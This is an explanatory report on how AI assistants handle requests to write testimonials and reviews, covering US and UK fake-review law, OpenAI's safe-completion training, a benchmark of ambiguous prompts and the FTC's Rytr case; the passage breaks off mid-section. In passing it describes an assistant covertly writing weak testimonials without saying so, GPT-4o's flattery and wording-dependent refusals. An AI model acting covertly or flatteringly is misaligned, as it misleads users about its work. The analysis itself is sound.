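# Sample labels, placeholders and disclosure prompts when AI assistants are asked to write reviews and testimonials

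## Review and testimonial requests, and four responses short of refusal

Businesses use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write marketing copy, including praise in a customer's voice, such as testimonials for a website or reviews for a business listing. Designers use such text as filler while laying out a page, but it becomes fraud once a shopper takes it for the words of a real customer. An assistant usually cannot tell how the user will use the text. Between refusing and writing what the user asked for, it has at least four options: mark the text as a sample, leave blanks where the facts belong, advise the user to disclose any paid or personal tie, or offer to draft a message asking real customers for their views. No study appears to have directly measured whether these responses prevent any abuse or only inconvenience honest users, and most of the relevant evidence comes from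 related settings.

### One request, answered six ways

Take the request "Write five customer testimonials for my cleaning company", with nothing before or after it.

A refusal is short. The assistant replies that it will not write statements from customers who may not exist, and leaves it there.

If the assistant simply complies, it writes five finished testimonials from invented customers, such as "They've done our flat every Tuesday since March and I've never had to ask twice. Karen M., Leeds." The business owner can paste all five straight into a website.

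When the assistant uses a sample label, it writes the same quotations and adds words such as "Sample text, not a real customer". The label can appear inside every quotation or once in the message above them. If it appears only above them, a user who copies just the quotations loses the label.

Placeholders are visible blanks that somebody has to fill in before the text is fit to publish, as in "Before we hired [company], our [room or office] was [problem]. Now [result achieved]. [Customer name], [town]." Offices commonly use them. For example, *Warning Letter* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) template for companies the agency suspects of breaking its review rule, has bracketed blanks for the misconduct and the attorney's name.

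With a disclosure prompt, the assistant writes the testimonials and advises the user that any from an employee, a relative of the owner or someone who got a free clean should say so. Lawyers call such a tie a material connection, meaning a payment, gift, job or family relationship that could change how readers weigh the praise. The best-known way to disclose one is "#ad", but FTC staff also accept plain wording such as "my wife's company's" from a relative.

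In the feedback-request offer, the assistant proposes a message to customers instead of the five quotations: "Hello [name], thank you for having us on Tuesday. Could you tell us in two or three sentences how it went, good or bad? With your permission we'd like to put some of the replies on our website."

An assistant can combine these four responses, which are all forms of partial compliance: the user gets some of what they asked for, or gets it on conditions. Partial compliance is open when the assistant tells the user what it held back or changed, and covert when it does not. In a covert version of the cleaning-company answer, the assistant would write five deliberately unpersuasive testimonials without telling the owner that it had done so or why. The owner would conclude that the tool is bad at marketing copy. An honest owner would then have no reason to supply the context that would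 have got them better text, and a dishonest one would try another tool.

Users can see labels and blanks, so they can tell that something changed even if the assistant gives no reason. When the assistant writes a feedback request instead, the change is clear if it says, "I haven't written the five testimonials, because I would have to make up the customers; here is a message you could send to real ones." If it presents the same message as though it were what the user asked for, the user has to guess what happened.

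### Who sends it

Several quite different people could plausibly type that sentence:

- a web designer who needs something in the testimonial box so that a client can judge the layout
- a teacher preparing a lesson on how to spot fake praise
- a novelist whose character runs a cleaning firm
- a researcher who is building a fake-review detector and needs machine-written examples to train it on
- the owner of the company, whose client has told them "write something and I'll sign it off"
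- a seller who will put all five on the website tonight under invented names.

The request is ambiguous because its wording fits both an honest and a deceptive purpose. The word "my" doesn't settle which, since designers often write in the client's voice. A wish for realistic text doesn't settle it either, since a designer wants the quotations in a mock-up to look real, and the detector researcher wants the most convincing fakes of anybody. The assistant could ask what the text is for, and an honest user would answer truthfully, but the seller could easily lie and type "it's for a mock-up".

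Sometimes the purpose is clear from the request. A request for forty reviews in forty voices, with a few spelling mistakes and dates spread over three months, for posting on a named platform, leaves little doubt that the sender plans to post fake reviews. The four responses matter for the many other requests, whose purpose is unclear. The share of these that comes from each kind of sender is unknown.

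A request made in good faith can also lead to a published fake testimonial. A designer may ask for filler and hand over the site, and the client may then launch it with Karen M.'s testimonial still on the front page, without either of them intending to deceive visitors. Labels and blanks could plausibly help prevent this accident even if they do nothing to stop a determined seller, so accidental and deliberate publication are worth considering separately.

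Whichever route the text takes, the harm falls on people who had no part in the conversation. *Five Stars Only*, Osborne's (2026) report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes shoppers who lose money because fake reviews hide the quality of what they buy, and who in the worst cases buy something dangerous. Rivals with bought ratings also outrank honest sellers, who have little recourse, and some are tempted to buy fake reviews themselves. In the statement accompanying its rule on reviews, the FTC (2024) quoted a member of the public who found review sections "functionally useless" because it was impossible to tell which reviews a company had paid for. This loss of trust harms every business with genuine reviews, even those whose competitors don't use fake ones.

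This makes the request unlike most of what people ask an assistant to write. A poor cover letter hurts the user who asked for it, but here the harm falls on the shopper, who never sees the assistant's caveats in the chat. Those caveats protect the shopper only if they change what the user does next, and a warning inside the text helps only if it is still there when the text is published.

### Wording an experience and inventing one

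Suppose a client of the cleaning company tells the owner on the phone that the crew got red wine out of a carpet two hours before her daughter's party. She dislikes writing, so the owner gives the story to the assistant, which turns it into two sentences, and the client reads them and agrees to put her name underneath. This is a genuine testimonial even though the assistant chose the words, because the client and the events are real. If there had been no phone call and the assistant had invented the story, the same two sentences would be a fabrication.

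Nearly all of the later argument depends on this distinction. It also explains why readers can't tell from the output alone whether it is fake, since that depends on whether something happened outside the text.

US regulators draw the same line. FTC staff advise that a business may supply the text of a testimonial if it has a reasonable basis to conclude that the text is truthful about the speaker's experience. An owner may therefore draft a testimonial for a client to sign if the client received the service described. The FTC's example of the opposite case is its complaint against Google over a smartphone campaign. It alleged that Google had radio personalities at iHeartMedia record testimonials from a standard script and declined to give them the phone when they asked for it. The presenters were real and spoke the words themselves, but they had not used the phone.

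Embellishment is an awkward case between an accurate testimonial and an invented one. Say the owner gives the assistant these notes: "Dana, office on Mill Road, client for two years, likes that we're punctual." The assistant writes, "In two years they have never once been late." Dana and the contract are real, but nobody claimed that the company was never late. A language model asked to make a note more persuasive can easily produce a sentence like that, and the owner and Dana may not notice.

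The FTC takes "experience" to mean what happened when the person used the product or service, and separates it from the person's opinion. The rule therefore covers an invented record of punctuality, but not Dana signing "the best cleaners in Leeds" while privately thinking them average. British guidance looks stricter here. *Fake reviews* (2025), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives as an example of a fake review one that says a trader met expectations when it did not.

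### What the law forbids

The American rule, 16 CFR Part 465, took effect on 21 October 2024 and defines both consumer reviews and testimonials. A consumer review is a customer's evaluation, real or purported, that appears on a site or page that collects such evaluations, even if it is only a star rating. A testimonial is an advertising message that readers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of a real customer or celebrity. Praise from Karen M. is a review if it appears on the company's Google listing and a testimonial if it appears on the company's own home page.

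A review can also be a testimonial. FTC staff treat it as one if the business paid for it, and it becomes one when the business copies it into its advertising. The distinction matters because a business is responsible for testimonials it puts on its own website, since it is disseminating them, but is not liable for fakes among customer reviews that it merely hosts.

Section 465.2 bars a business from writing, creating or selling a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or service, or what their experience with it was. A business also may not buy such a review, or spread such a testimonial about itself, if it knew or should have known that it was false. A further clause covers false reviews that a business obtains from its managers, staff or their close relatives for posting elsewhere.

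The section exempts businesses from the "should have known" duties when reviews result from a general request to purchasers. The FTC says a general request goes to a large group, such as everyone who bought in a given period, and that a message sent only to customers the business believes are happy does not qualify. A court can impose civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC letter, but only with proof that the business actually knew its conduct was unlawful or that the circumstances plainly implied it was.

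Under the FTC's rule, ordinary consumers cannot be liable for what they write in a review, but an advertising agency that writes a false testimonial can be, and the same reasoning would seem to cover a freelance designer. Several features of the rule exclude honest uses. The FTC refused a trade association's request to drop the word "published" from the definition of a review, reasoning that a review which never appears does not in itself deceive consumers. It added the words about material misrepresentation after commenters worried about satire. It also agreed that viewers could not reasonably take an obviously fictional dramatisation for an endorsement.

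On that reading, the novelist and the teacher face no legal risk, and neither does the designer as long as the mock-up is not published as the real thing. The FTC has not said so explicitly, but a quotation visibly labeled as a sample is arguably not a testimonial at all, because a reasonable reader would not take it for a customer's experience. The label's legal value then depends on whether that reader can still see it.

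AI authorship alone does not break the rule. FTC staff write that the rule has no blanket prohibition on AI-generated avatars in marketing, and that it bans an avatar's testimonial only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. The FTC's case against the writing service Rytr raised the separate question of whether the maker of a writing tool breaks the law by generating such text for others.

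The United Kingdom has banned fake reviews since 6 April 2025. Schedule 20 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* defines a fake review as one that purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience. It prohibits submitting a fake review or commissioning someone else to write one, and "writing" includes creating by any means. The term "consumer review" is broad enough to cover what American law calls a testimonial. The Competition and Markets Authority's examples of banned conduct include buying or selling reviews that appear to be written by individual consumers but are generated by software.

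The Act also prohibits offering traders services that facilitate any of this. The CMA's examples are services for setting up accounts that escape detection and sites that knowingly let brokers advertise. They don't include general writing assistants. The law firm TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* (2026) reports that the CMA announced its first formal fake-review cases under the Act on 27 March 2026, with possible penalties of up to 10% of global turnover.

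According to EU Monitor, a 2019 European Union directive added fake consumer reviews to the list of commercial practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The European Commission's *Unfair commercial practices directive* page says the change applies from 28 May 2022. *Fake and manipulated reviews*, a summary by the marketing vendor Make Influence, describes separate bans on submitting or commissioning false reviews or endorsements and on claiming that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check.

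### Three failings in a fake testimonial

A bad testimonial can go wrong in three ways, and the four responses do not all address the same one.

The person may be invented, as Karen M. was. The person may also be real and the experience invented. For example, Karen could be the owner's neighbour, who has never used the company and lends her name as a favour. Or Karen may be a long-standing client who means every word but received three free cleans for the testimonial. In that case the testimonial contains no false statement, but it omits the payment, which readers would want to know about.

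Sample labels and placeholders address invention. A label shows readers that the words did not come from a customer, and a placeholder leaves the name or result blank instead of inventing it. Neither does much about a hidden payment, because a true testimonial from a client who was paid needs no label and has no blanks. A disclosure prompt helps with hidden payment but not with invention. It is useful for a real customer like Karen, who received free cleans, but adding "#ad" to a made-up quotation reveals a commercial purpose and still leaves readers believing the customer is real. The FTC wrote that "No disclosure can adequately cure a false review" when it rejected a proposal to allow payment for positive reviews as long as the reviewer disclosed it.

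American law also treats hidden payment separately from fake reviews. Part 465 requires disclosure only from company insiders and, in some cases, their relatives, while paid influencers fall under the older FTC Act. The British schedule covers concealed incentives and fake reviews in the same paragraph. The CMA interprets it as allowing incentives if readers are told about them and the review still reflects a genuine experience.

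The offer to write a feedback request addresses invention by finding a person with an experience to report, but it can introduce a payment problem. An owner who gets few replies may add a discount for anyone who writes back, and each resulting testimonial then has a material connection to disclose. If the discount is only for five-star reviews, the owner has broken section 465.4 of the American rule, which forbids paying for a particular sentiment. FTC staff say that asking the reviewers to mention the incentive does not fix this.

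## The case for helping on conditions

None of the four responses deals with both invented content and hidden payment, so none is a complete safeguard. They are still worth using, because an assistant that cannot tell a web designer from a fraudulent seller has to send both the same reply, and it can at least choose one that helps the designer more than the seller.

### One reply for every sender

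Suppose a hundred people send the bare request for five cleaning-company testimonials. Ninety have an honest use for the text and ten plan to post it as real. Nobody knows the true split, so these figures are invented to make the options easier to compare. If the assistant refuses everyone, ninety people go without something harmless, but if it complies with everyone, ten sellers have fakes ready to publish.

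Now suppose the assistant writes the quotations and adds "Sample text, not a real customer" to each. An honest user who doesn't want the label needs perhaps ten seconds to delete it, which comes to fifteen minutes across all ninety. That time is worth spending if the label deters even one seller, or reminds one designer's client to replace Karen M. before the site goes live. Because labels take so little time to remove, a small effect would be enough to justify them, but if they have no effect, the time is wasted.

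A good condition should impose little burden, but it should also hinder dishonest users more than honest ones. The four responses differ a lot in how well they do this.

A label barely separates the designer from the seller. It is little trouble for the designer, since the client knows the page is a draft, but the seller can easily delete it. Placeholders work slightly better, because an owner with real customers already has the names and results, while a seller has to make them up. But making up a name and a town takes a minute, and the seller can ask the assistant to do it. A disclosure prompt is useful to an owner who didn't know that free cleans need to be mentioned, but a seller can ignore it.

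Offering to draft a feedback request distinguishes most sharply between an owner with clients, who can send it the same afternoon, and a seller with no customers, who gets nothing to post. But the designer, the teacher and the novelist can't use it either, so an assistant that offered nothing else would in effect be refusing several honest senders.

### Grading the reply instead of the person

OpenAI has built a training method on a similar idea. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) start from a weakness in the older approach, which taught a model to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained that way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise but refused the one that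 began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", so the refusal depended only on the wording.

Testimonials have the same problem, because an assistant might refuse a seller who asks for "fake reviews" but help one who asks for "customer quotes for my website".

Safe completion, the method Yuan and colleagues propose, judges the reply rather than the user. In the first of two training stages, a reasoning model receives a request and OpenAI's written policy for that type of content, works through the policy and answers. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The model in training then learns from the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so it has to learn to apply the policy without seeing it. The examples teach it three kinds of reply: a direct answer when the request is harmless, a high-level answer when the content is restricted but not banned outright, and a refusal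 that gives a reason and offers alternatives.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and receives a reward for each one. The reward is the product of two scores:

$$r = h \times s$$

The safety score, *s*, runs from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness, *h*, also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's wider goals with good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Because the two scores are multiplied, a dangerous reply gets 0 no matter how useful it is. A bare "I can't help with that" also scores low, because it is safe but offers little help. When a full answer would score too low on safety, the model does better by looking for another way to help.

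OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour accordingly. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, but it now depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. Intent still matters in extreme cases. If a user states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse to provide even information that it would give to somebody else.

#### Results for GPT-5 and o3

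The team tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each. A reasoning model marked each reply safe or unsafe and sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and "dual-use". The last category is close to what this report calls ambiguous requests. GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completion, gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

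Human reviewers broadly agreed. Without seeing OpenAI's policy, they compared replies to 2,000 of the prompts, which were about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. GPT-5 also produced half as many replies that they considered clearly unsafe.

But GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training, so the method may not explain all of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in safety training. Safe completion again made replies to dual-use prompts safer. Safety changed little on benign and malicious prompts, though it declined slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity. The human safety ratings were 90% and 87%.

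The automatic helpfulness scores also need caution, because the four-point scale gives a flat refusal 1 and a reply with useful alternatives 3. A model trained to offer alternatives was therefore likely to gain whether or not users wanted them. The smaller model's largest gain, more than a full point, came on malicious prompts, which the older version had mostly refused. The human preference for the newer models is better evidence, although OpenAI ran that study as well, on its own models. Both production models are also dated. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's retirement for that August, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

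Anthropic seems to have moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues cite its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports a preference for replies that are both within policy and more helpful, although Anthropic did not train on a combined score like theirs.

#### Does the method fit testimonials?

The reward formula can't settle how an assistant should answer the cleaning company until someone decides, in the content policy, how unsafe an invented testimonial is. To illustrate with made-up scores, suppose a grader gives five finished testimonials full marks for helpfulness. If the policy treats them as ordinary marketing copy, *s* is 1, the reply earns the maximum reward, and training gives the model no reason to add a label. If the policy treats them as a moderate violation, *s* is 0.5 and the reply earns 0.5, which is less than the reward for a feedback request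 that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety.

When someone asks about pyrogens for fireworks, the danger lies in particular numbers, and leaving them out makes the reply less dangerous wherever it ends up. A testimonial has no comparable ingredient to leave out. Two sentences that are harmless in a mock-up would be fraudulent on a live site, so checking the text cannot fully replace knowing how it will be used.

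Placeholders in a testimonial are still partly comparable to the circuit template GPT-5 offered when it declined to give the firing currents and resistances. The template used symbols that the user could replace with the manufacturer's values. In both cases, the assistant supplies the structure and leaves the facts to somebody who has them. But a made-up customer can still sell a cleaning service effectively, whereas a made-up resistance may fail when somebody tries to use it.

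### Why a safer task beats a vaguer answer

If the assistant is going to withhold something, it matters what it withholds. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on this, from a benchmark that keeps the task fixed and changes the apparent purpose. Its 805 prompts are divided into 115 sets, each containing a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version.

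A test set about testimonials might include three versions of a request. The benign version asks for sample quotations for a draft page, which the client will replace with real ones. The ambiguous version asks only for five testimonials. The malicious version asks for five to publish under invented names. A well-calibrated assistant would help fully with the first, help within limits on the second, and refuse or redirect the third. Testing the three together shows whether a change of purpose changes the answer. Without that comparison, a model can get a decent average score by treating all three alike.

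OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Four human annotators reviewed the sets and judged that 97.8% of the ambiguous prompts had both plausible honest uses and plausible harmful ones. The researchers ran 20 models and sorted their replies to the ambiguous prompts into four modes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded safety and helpfulness.

| Response mode | Share of replies to ambiguous prompts | Share of that mode judged unsafe |
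|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Very small | Not reported |
| High-level answer to the original request | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Concrete answer to a safer task | Just over half | 18.65% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.60% | 52.06% |

Replies that stayed on the risky topic but used general terms (second row) were unsafe at least as often as direct answers. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that a vague answer can keep the question's harmful framing and still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Replies that turned the request into a safer task and did that task properly were unsafe a little more than a third as often as direct answers.

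Staying safe on ambiguous requests did not seem to make a model much less helpful. Among tasks where a model stayed safe on both the benign and the ambiguous version, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A grading model produced that figure, so it is weak evidence about how real users feel, but it suggests that a safe answer to an ambiguous request can still be a good one.

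#### Where the four responses fall

Matching Uppaal and colleagues' modes to the four responses requires inference, because they did not test testimonials. The feedback-request offer looks most like a concrete answer to a safer task, since the owner wants praise from customers and the assistant helps to get some from customers who exist. A labelled sample looks like a direct answer with a label added. The reply contains everything the seller wanted, and the seller can delete the label with a few keystrokes. If the pattern carries over to testimonials, the feedback request should be much safer than the labelled sample.

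Placeholders are harder to classify. A template with "[problem]" and "[result achieved]" might be no better than a high-level answer, because it still has the structure of a testimonial and leaves the user to fill in anything. The assistant can make the task safer with little change to the text by presenting the template as a form for a customer to complete, or for the owner to complete from a customer's words, with an instruction such as "Fill these in with what Dana told you."

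With a disclosure prompt, the assistant answers directly and then gives advice about publication, an approach that doesn't correspond to any of the modes. Any protection the prompt offers depends on the user taking the advice.

The same reasoning suggests a better reply for the designer, who has no use for a message to customers. The assistant can more safely fill the testimonial box with a description of what belongs there, such as "Two sentences from a regular client about punctuality go here." This text is roughly the right length for judging the layout and would look wrong to anyone who saw it on a finished site. Designers who want to show a client how persuasive the page could be will probably find it too dull.

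#### Reasons for caution

The unsafe rates do not prove that switching to a safer task causes the improvement. Each model chose its own mode for each prompt, and models may have reframed the requests that were easiest to reframe. Nobody compared results after assigning the same prompt to different modes. The comparison is also partly circular, because a grader is already likely to judge a reply safe if it counts as "a safer task". The two judgements are not identical, though, since 18.65% of these replies were still judged unsafe.

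The researchers compared the grader's harm ratings with those of human annotators on 120 prompts, using replies from one Llama model. The grader came close to human accuracy overall, but on ambiguous prompts, which are the ones that matter here, it rated harm about 0.7 points lower than the humans did on a 0-to-3 scale. The true unsafe rates may therefore be higher than the table suggests, and the gap between modes could be larger or smaller.

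The benchmark's biggest limitation is probably that its tasks differ from writing testimonials. One of its seven areas of harm is fraud and deception, which covers tricking people out of money or trust. But its six types of task are explanation, recommendation, planning, troubleshooting, optimisation and the transformation of text that the user supplies. None of these is composing persuasive text from nothing, which a testimonial request requires. The test also stops after one exchange. In real use, an owner who receives a feedback request can reply "No, just write them", and the reframing helps only if the assistant has a sensible second answer.

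### What OpenAI instructs its models to do

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In the version dated 27 October 2025, the instructions on unclear intent seem at first to favour writing the testimonials without conditions. When a request is ambiguous, a model should assume good intentions and normally comply unless another rule forbids it. It should never ask about a user's purpose in order to decide whether to refuse, so an assistant would not make its help depend on the owner's answer to "Is this for a mock-up?" It could still ask for facts it needs, such as what the clients actually said.

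OpenAI has revised the document twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. The release notes list small edits and changes concerning teenage users, false premises and the limits of what models can do, but no change to the treatment of unclear intent.

A comment in the October version gives a further reason to leave conditions out. OpenAI notes that its usage policies prohibit "spamming and scamming", but that such violations are hard to prevent through model behaviour because they depend on how people use the text afterwards. It says it deals with them mainly at the level of the whole system, and elsewhere mentions blocking particular requests, watching for unusual activity and acting against users' accounts. Fake testimonials pose the same problem, since their harm also begins at publication. An account that produces hundreds of reviews in a week should be easier to notice through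 system-level monitoring than through any single conversation.

Other parts of the same document allow the middle position. When intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess and to state its assumptions. The assistant can use a sample label to show the user that it has assumed the text is for a draft. OpenAI also wants models to consider the preferences of third parties when interpreting a request, and these would seem to include shoppers.

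The closest parallel to the feedback-request offer is a case in which a user asks how to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. In OpenAI's model answer, the assistant declines to help with the signature but offers information on appeals, patient advocacy and the hospital's billing department. The user has a legitimate goal but wants to use forgery to reach it. A business owner who asks for testimonials from invented customers to win visitors' trust is in much the same position. The parallel doesn't apply to the designer, who isn't trying to pass off anybody's words as real.

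#### Showing the user what changed

OpenAI's instructions are much clearer about how to give partial help than about when. In one example, a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people. The model should write the advertisement without the exclusion and tell the user what it left out and why. This is open partial compliance in the sense used earlier. More generally, a model that cannot carry out an instruction should make that clear, and should not quietly apply a higher-level rule in a way that misleads the user. An assistant that presented deliberately weak testimonials as its best effort would break that principle.

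The examples also show that a warning does not always make content acceptable. In one, a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to ISIS. A reply that condemns ISIS and then writes the pamphlet is a violation, because the content is disallowed "even with a disclaimer". In another, a user asks for an example of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. The model may reproduce a short quotation in that case if it clearly labels what it is.

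The stakes are far higher than with cleaning testimonials, but the distinction is useful. A label can show readers what a legitimate sample is, but it doesn't make it acceptable to write text for a purpose the user has already shown to be harmful. If a seller asks for forty reviews to post on a named platform, an assistant that added "sample" to each would be helping with the fraud while denying it.

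OpenAI also treats text that the user supplies more leniently than text the model makes up. A model may translate, summarise or correct restricted material from the user, provided it adds nothing disallowed. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material and the extra risk is small. The rule is about sensitive content rather than marketing, but it suggests a sensible way to handle a real customer's story. The assistant can tidy the client's account of the wine on the carpet, but it should not add a claim of perfect punctuality that she never made.

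#### Keeping the caveats short

Conditions can turn into lecturing, which OpenAI has been trying to reduce. In its example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The preferred answer mentions that the industry is heavily regulated and then provides the plan, while an answer that opens with ethical questions counts as a violation. By that standard, an assistant could tell the cleaning company's owner in one sentence that a client who received free cleans should mention it. A paragraph on honesty in advertising would go too far if the owner has given no sign of dishonesty.

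OpenAI has taken the same approach in updates to ChatGPT. It wrote that the 3 March 2026 version of GPT-5.3 Instant cuts unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and two weeks later it announced another update to reduce teaser phrases such as "If you want…". An offer to draft a feedback request could easily become such a teaser if the assistant ends its reply by promising the message and makes the owner ask for it. Drafting the message straight away avoids this and saves the owner a step.

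### How far models follow the instructions

A published instruction is evidence only of what a company intends. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target and does not claim that its models already meet it perfectly.

*SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their makers' published specifications, reports significant gaps. It cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, contrary to OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of reward could discourage labels and blanks. An owner who wanted five finished quotations may well give a thumbs-down to a reply full of brackets, and a model trained on enough of those ratings would learn to leave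 the brackets out, even if its instructions recommend them.

A model that has learned the right policy may still not apply it. Uppaal and colleagues took ambiguous prompts that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model, without showing it the earlier answer, what sort of response would be appropriate. Sometimes it chose unrestricted help, which means it had missed the risk. In other cases it correctly chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had failed to give one. GPT-5.4 was notable for the second kind of failure.

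Wording also made a large difference. Uppaal and colleagues put each ambiguous request to a model in five phrasings. All five replies were safe for 53% of requests, only some were safe for 25%, and none were safe for 21%. Testimonial requests could easily show a similar pattern. "Write five customer testimonials" might produce labelled samples while "I need some quotes from happy clients" produces five finished ones, so a seller who dislikes the first answer could get the second by rephrasing.

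None of these results is specific to reviews. A test of review writing would fit naturally in OpenAI's suite for measuring how well models follow the company's instructions, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) present in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

A useful test would give current assistants the benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the testimonial request, each phrased in several ways. It would record which of the six replies each assistant gave, and whether any label appeared inside the quotations or only in the surrounding message. The test should then run for at least one more turn, in which the user asks the assistant to remove the label or fill in the blanks, because an assistant that agrees immediately has delayed the seller by only one message.

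## Two opposing views: decline invented testimony, or write it without conditions

If a seller can delete a label, or get the blanks filled in with one more message, an assistant might do better to drop these conditions. It could decline to invent customers, or it could write the testimonials as asked and leave fraud to the regulators and platforms that police what people publish. The dispute over Rytr, a writing service with a "Testimonial & Review" function, produced a serious argument for each position. The FTC brought the case in September 2024, won a ban on the function, and set the ban aside in December 2025.

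### Reviews from almost no input

Rytr offered 43 types of text, from emails to story plots, and had included reviews since April 2021. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user chose a language and a tone such as "convincing" or "critical", typed a title or a few keywords, and could ask for up to three versions. Subscribers got unlimited text of every type for $29 a month.

The form did not require the user to describe any experience, so the model made one up. The FTC gave four examples:

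| What the user typed | What Rytr added |
|---|---|
| "this product" and "dog shampoo" | The reviewer's dog sheds less and has a shinier coat |
| "this roofing contractor" and "roof damage repair" | The price was fair, and the firm surveyed the property and handled the insurance paperwork |
| "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection" | The reviewer is a roofer who has used the company for over two years |
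| The name of a replica Gucci messenger bag | The bag holds eight litres and has a hard, scratch-resistant shell |

The invented roofer is probably the most misleading of these, because a homeowner would reasonably give extra weight to praise from someone in the trade. The FTC alleged that reviews like this "would almost certainly be false" for anyone who published them. The bare request for five cleaning-company testimonials has the same problem, because it names a type of business and leaves the model to make up what the customers saw.

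The FTC also had Rytr's usage records. Since the function began, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000 and 630 more than 100. One subscriber generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another produced hundreds for garage-door repair companies in 13 named cities. A third generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" handbags and watches in December 2022 alone. Checking those reviews for one minute each would have taken 653 hours, or about 27 days without a break.

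These totals may overstate how many reviews people meant to use, because someone who asks for three versions and keeps the best may add three to the count. Extra drafts could explain a subscriber with 120 reviews, but they are unlikely to explain one with 83,000.

The FTC concluded that the function had "no or de minimis" legitimate use, meaning none or too little to matter. It charged Rytr with giving subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, the legal term for equipping someone else to commit a deception. It also charged that selling the function was an unfair practice, because it was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh.

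Rytr had withdrawn the function by the time the FTC announced the case. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. The final order, which the FTC approved by three votes to two, barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or promoted for that purpose, whether or not the user had a real experience to describe. The order bound only Rytr, and its wording would not obviously have covered a general assistant, which can write a testimonial but isn't sold for that purpose.

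### The case for declining

In a comment to the FTC, Truth in Advertising (2024), an American group that campaigns against deceptive marketing, supported the ban on Rytr's review-writing function. It argued that people bought the function to fabricate reviews, so the case did not depend on a theoretical risk of misuse. The group said that consumers have no financial reason to pay for help with honest reviews, and that Rytr seemed to market to companies, marketers and entrepreneurs instead. It added that honest businesses could still use Rytr's other tools, including those for writing advertisements and captions, because the ban did not cover them.

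The argument about who would pay is weaker than it looks, because Rytr had a free plan and a subscription covered all 43 types of text. Somebody who paid for help with emails could draft a review at no extra cost. Marketing to businesses also does not show that the buyers were dishonest, since an owner may draft a truthful testimonial for a client to sign.

The group's better point is that users did not have to enter anything about an experience. If the form had asked "What did the company do for you?" and the model had used only the answer, an honest customer would have lost very little. A subscriber who wanted 39,200 handbag reviews would have had to invent thousands of answers first.

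An assistant could follow the same rule and write up only experiences that people report. It would then turn down the bare request for five testimonials.

That rule shuts out designers, teachers and novelists, a problem that neither the complaint nor the comment addresses. An exception for anyone who claims to be one of them would also let in sellers willing to lie.

### The case for writing the draft

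Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the complaint. Ferguson (2024) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the function had an obvious legitimate use, helping people write reviews. A customer who finds writing difficult could take a draft, remove whatever was wrong and post an honest review. Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use, but he found no facts in the complaint to support that claim.

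Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, went further and argued that even the invented details can help. In her dog shampoo example, a customer who would not have thought to mention shedding reads the draft, remembers that the dog has been shedding more, and corrects the sentence. Shoppers then learn about a drawback that the review might otherwise have left out. Honest sellers can also benefit if the tool encourages their customers to write reviews they would never have written unaided.

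The shampoo example works only if the customer corrects the draft, and somebody in a hurry could easily leave in the mention of a shinier coat. Holyoak criticised the majority for assuming that users posted drafts without checking them, and thought it implausible that Rytr would offer three versions to people who intended to do that. But a seller who wants variety could use all three. Nobody in the case produced evidence of how often users edited their drafts.

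Both dissenters also objected that the complaint did not identify any Rytr review that anyone had posted. This is a serious gap, especially since the FTC had the text of some drafts and could presumably have searched for them online. But it doesn't show that the subscriber with 83,000 reviews never used them. Holyoak acknowledged in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts seemed likely to be fake if anyone had used them.

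#### Is a language model like a pencil?

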